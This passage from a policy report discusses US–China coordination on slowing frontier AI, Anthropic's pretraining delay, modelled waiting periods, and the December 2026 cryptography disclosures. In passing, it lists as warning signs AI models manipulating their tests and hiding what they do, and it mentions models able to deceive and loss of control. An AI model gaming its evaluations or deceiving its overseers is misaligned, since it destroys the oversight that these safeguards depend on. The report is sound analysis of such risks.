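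A good threshold can also become outdated as models improve. One based on The Last Ones, for example, would by now flag every leading model. Governments could reduce the problem by using several thresholds and attaching mild responses to the low ones. A false alarm that leads only to a phone call and a second test does little harm, so people are less likely to ignore the next alarm. Governments could reserve more disruptive responses, such as a delay, for higher scores.

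### Shared warning signs

In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026) proposes that the two governments watch for a set of early warning signs. Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against money laundering. She doubts that the two countries could negotiate a permanent speed limit for AI, but thinks they could agree on which catastrophes to avoid and when to brake.

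Her signs include rapid growth in the research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, and sharp progress towards dangerous biological or cyber capabilities. She would also watch for unusual jumps in chip use and for development methods that make it harder for people to see what their systems are doing. If the agreed signs showed a dangerous capability approaching faster than the safeguards against it, specified development steps would slow or pause before any model had the capability.

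These signs would give an earlier warning than a failed test, but most are visible only from inside a company. Outsiders might notice a jump in chip use, but they cannot tell how much of Alibaba's research its models did last month. Wagman accepts that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and to have serious enough consequences that each side does better by complying.

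She also recognises that restraint makes sense only if each side is confident that the other is constrained too. American models are usually ahead, so American companies would probably trigger the brakes first. If the brakes applied only to the country whose model triggered them, the United States would slow down while China caught up. If they applied to both, China would have to stop short of a capability that the United States had nearly reached, and would stay behind for as long as the pause lasted. China would therefore prefer the first rule and the United States the second.

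Short, renewable pauses would reduce the risk for the leading country. Both countries could stop the agreed steps for two weeks at a time and exchange evidence before each renewal. If China cheated and inspectors took a month to find out, the United States would lose about a month of its lead, which most estimates put at four months or more. China has no such lead, so it would need a different assurance, such as a fixed date on which the pause would end for both countries unless both renewed it.

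Enforcement is also harder than it is for money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force publicly lists countries with weak controls, and foreign banks then become wary of doing business with them. Nobody could put the same pressure on the United States or China over AI. Each would have to enforce the agreement against the other, most simply by resuming its own work.

### Calls to slow down together

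In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, to make slowing down possible. They did not call for an immediate slowdown. They wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but did not mention China by name. Ilya Sutskever, who heads Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing works only if countries do it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

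In his September essay, Amodei also wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments because the law makes some kinds of coordination between competitors difficult. He wanted democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone much and there was little to learn from studying them. He argued that an extra year or two of work on current models could now greatly reduce the danger.

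By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei was proposing a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Companies would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The government could block a model's release, or its training or use inside a company, under a defined procedure meant to avoid "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This would fill the gap in the government's powers over internal models and replace the sort of hidden oversight that VandeHei describes.

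Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping export controls, and he welcomes the incident channel. He rejects a full pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also backs three bills to tighten controls on chips. An official in Beijing could reasonably read this as a request to help slow the race while accepting a permanent disadvantage. Amodei's two aims are compatible from Washington's point of view, but he would need to offer China a reason to agree, and the only one that does not involve chips is the danger of losing control of AI.

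### What a six-week delay buys

Anthropic also slowed down a little on its own. Amodei announced that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes him in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* as saying that the company wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial, since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

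The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days, or between one and two hours per day of delay. Lifland (2026) reports the median in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* and thinks it is slightly too low. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic's other research continues, so it can start the January run with better methods than it had in November.

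The same group modelled waiting periods, which restrict the use of new models for research:

| Measure | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI automates nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, which Anthropic is trying as an experiment | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day wait, as Amodei proposes by law | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they assume generous conditions. The estimate for the longer wait, for example, assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. The figures also depend on a model of how AI research speeds itself up, which nobody can yet check against events. Still, restricting what a new model may do inside the company plausibly delays progress more than postponing one training run, because the model's help with research is what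 makes progress accelerate.

A short delay can also be worthwhile for reasons other than postponing capabilities. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to prevent the theft of its next model, the benefit could last as long as the model does.

### Whether a pause helps the rival

Many people in Washington would object that any American pause would help China. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The objection is strongest against a long pause by one country. If the United States stopped for a year while China continued, it could lose its whole lead and still face the danger it had stopped to avoid.

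The argument about competition with China is much weaker against Anthropic's delay. If the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only 2 or 3 days, it probably gives China only a few days too. Anyone who thinks the delay gives away much of the American lead must also think it slows dangerous capabilities by much more than the AI Futures Project estimates.

Amodei replies that the United States can take reasonable precautions because it is ahead, and that export controls can protect its lead in the meantime. Distillation somewhat strengthens his argument, since Chinese companies cannot copy a model that Anthropic has not trained. But the argument holds only if the safety work takes less time than China needs to catch up. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe requires many years of slower progress, far longer than the United States' lead. He would therefore pause AI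 research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would resume research as slowly as the United States could without losing.

Both men accept that the lead is short and disagree mainly about how long safety will take. If a year is enough, Amodei's plan could succeed with little help from Beijing. If it takes five years, no American lead will last that long, and an agreement with China becomes necessary, however unlikely it looks. Nobody knows how long it will take, which is a good reason to start negotiating before the answer is clear. The Center for American Progress made a similar case before the September talks. It urged the two governments to discuss how to moderate the speed of development and argued that it would be more foolish not to test the opening than to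 test it.

A different objection concerns who is asking for the slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei, its chief executive, proposed that everyone slow down, and he asks whether the industry should regulate itself at all. The objection shows why someone who does not sell the model should decide whether to slow down, though it does not show that Amodei is wrong about the danger. Amodei partly concedes the need for an outside decision in his November proposals, which would give the government the power to block a model.

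Governments may put off deciding how to respond to a bad result until something frightens them. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) explains why a one-sided slowdown fails and sketches a joint one that begins after a "warning shot", a serious event short of catastrophe. Officials would find it hard to design inspections and thresholds in the days after such an event, so they would do better to prepare them now.

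### The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secret and proves who sent them. Joint evaluation is meant to deal with discoveries like these, and how the two companies handled them shows who is told first.

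| Date | What happened | Who learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| "In recent months" | Researchers at each company found the weaknesses | The US government |
| 30 November | Anthropic published a separate, theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, which some newer standards use | Outside cryptographers and the US government first, then everyone |
| 2 December | The NSA urged the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to newer standards | The public, without details |
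| 5 December | The companies confirmed their discoveries in a joint statement | The public, with a few more details |

British and Australian agencies and eight technology companies supported the American call, according to *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026). The joint statement mentions no report to any government except the American one. It also leaves out which algorithms are affected, and how and exactly when the models found the weaknesses. The companies consulted the government on what to disclose, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) notes that nobody has said publicly whether the weaknesses only undermine some mathematical assumptions or break a standard completely.

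Anthropic treated its two results differently. The lattice attack had no practical consequences for today's security systems, so the company let other cryptographers examine it, as Matishak and Martin (2026) explained in *Feds*. The other weaknesses affect systems in use now, and publishing them could help an attacker before those systems are replaced.

Secrecy also caused alarm. People speculated that banks were days or weeks from being vulnerable, and Bitcoin's price plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes an American official who felt obliged to add that nobody needed to hoard food. The companies and the agencies then coordinated their statements to restore calm. Two governments that had agreed beforehand on the wording of such warnings might have avoided some of the confusion, even if they shared nothing else.

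Washington is very unlikely to give Beijing the details. A government that knows of a secret weakness can use it to read other countries' messages, which is part of the NSA's job. If Washington told China, Chinese engineers could repair their own systems, closing a source of intelligence, and use the weakness against anyone who had not yet repaired theirs. Chinese mathematicians who learned only the algorithm's name would still know where to look. A finding about loss of control has no such intelligence value, so it is much easier to share.

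China still has reason to want the weaknesses repaired. The companies wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs", so a Chinese company, or a criminal with a capable model, could find the same weaknesses. The United States could share the remedy without sharing the finding, as the public advice to adopt the newer standards already does. Chinese officials might hesitate to change their cryptography on the advice of a rival's spy agency, especially in the week when Anthropic cast doubt on the mathematics behind some of the newer standards. Johnson reports that the NSA has announced no plan to abandon ML-KEM, one of the affected algorithms, which is some evidence that the agency trusts its own advice.

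A secret weakness in old cryptography will lose some of its value as people replace the systems that use it. A presidential order from June gives American agencies until 2035 to replace theirs, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. But the NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read later, and replacing a system does not protect messages they have already copied. The weakness could therefore remain worth hiding from a rival long after both countries had stopped using the old systems.
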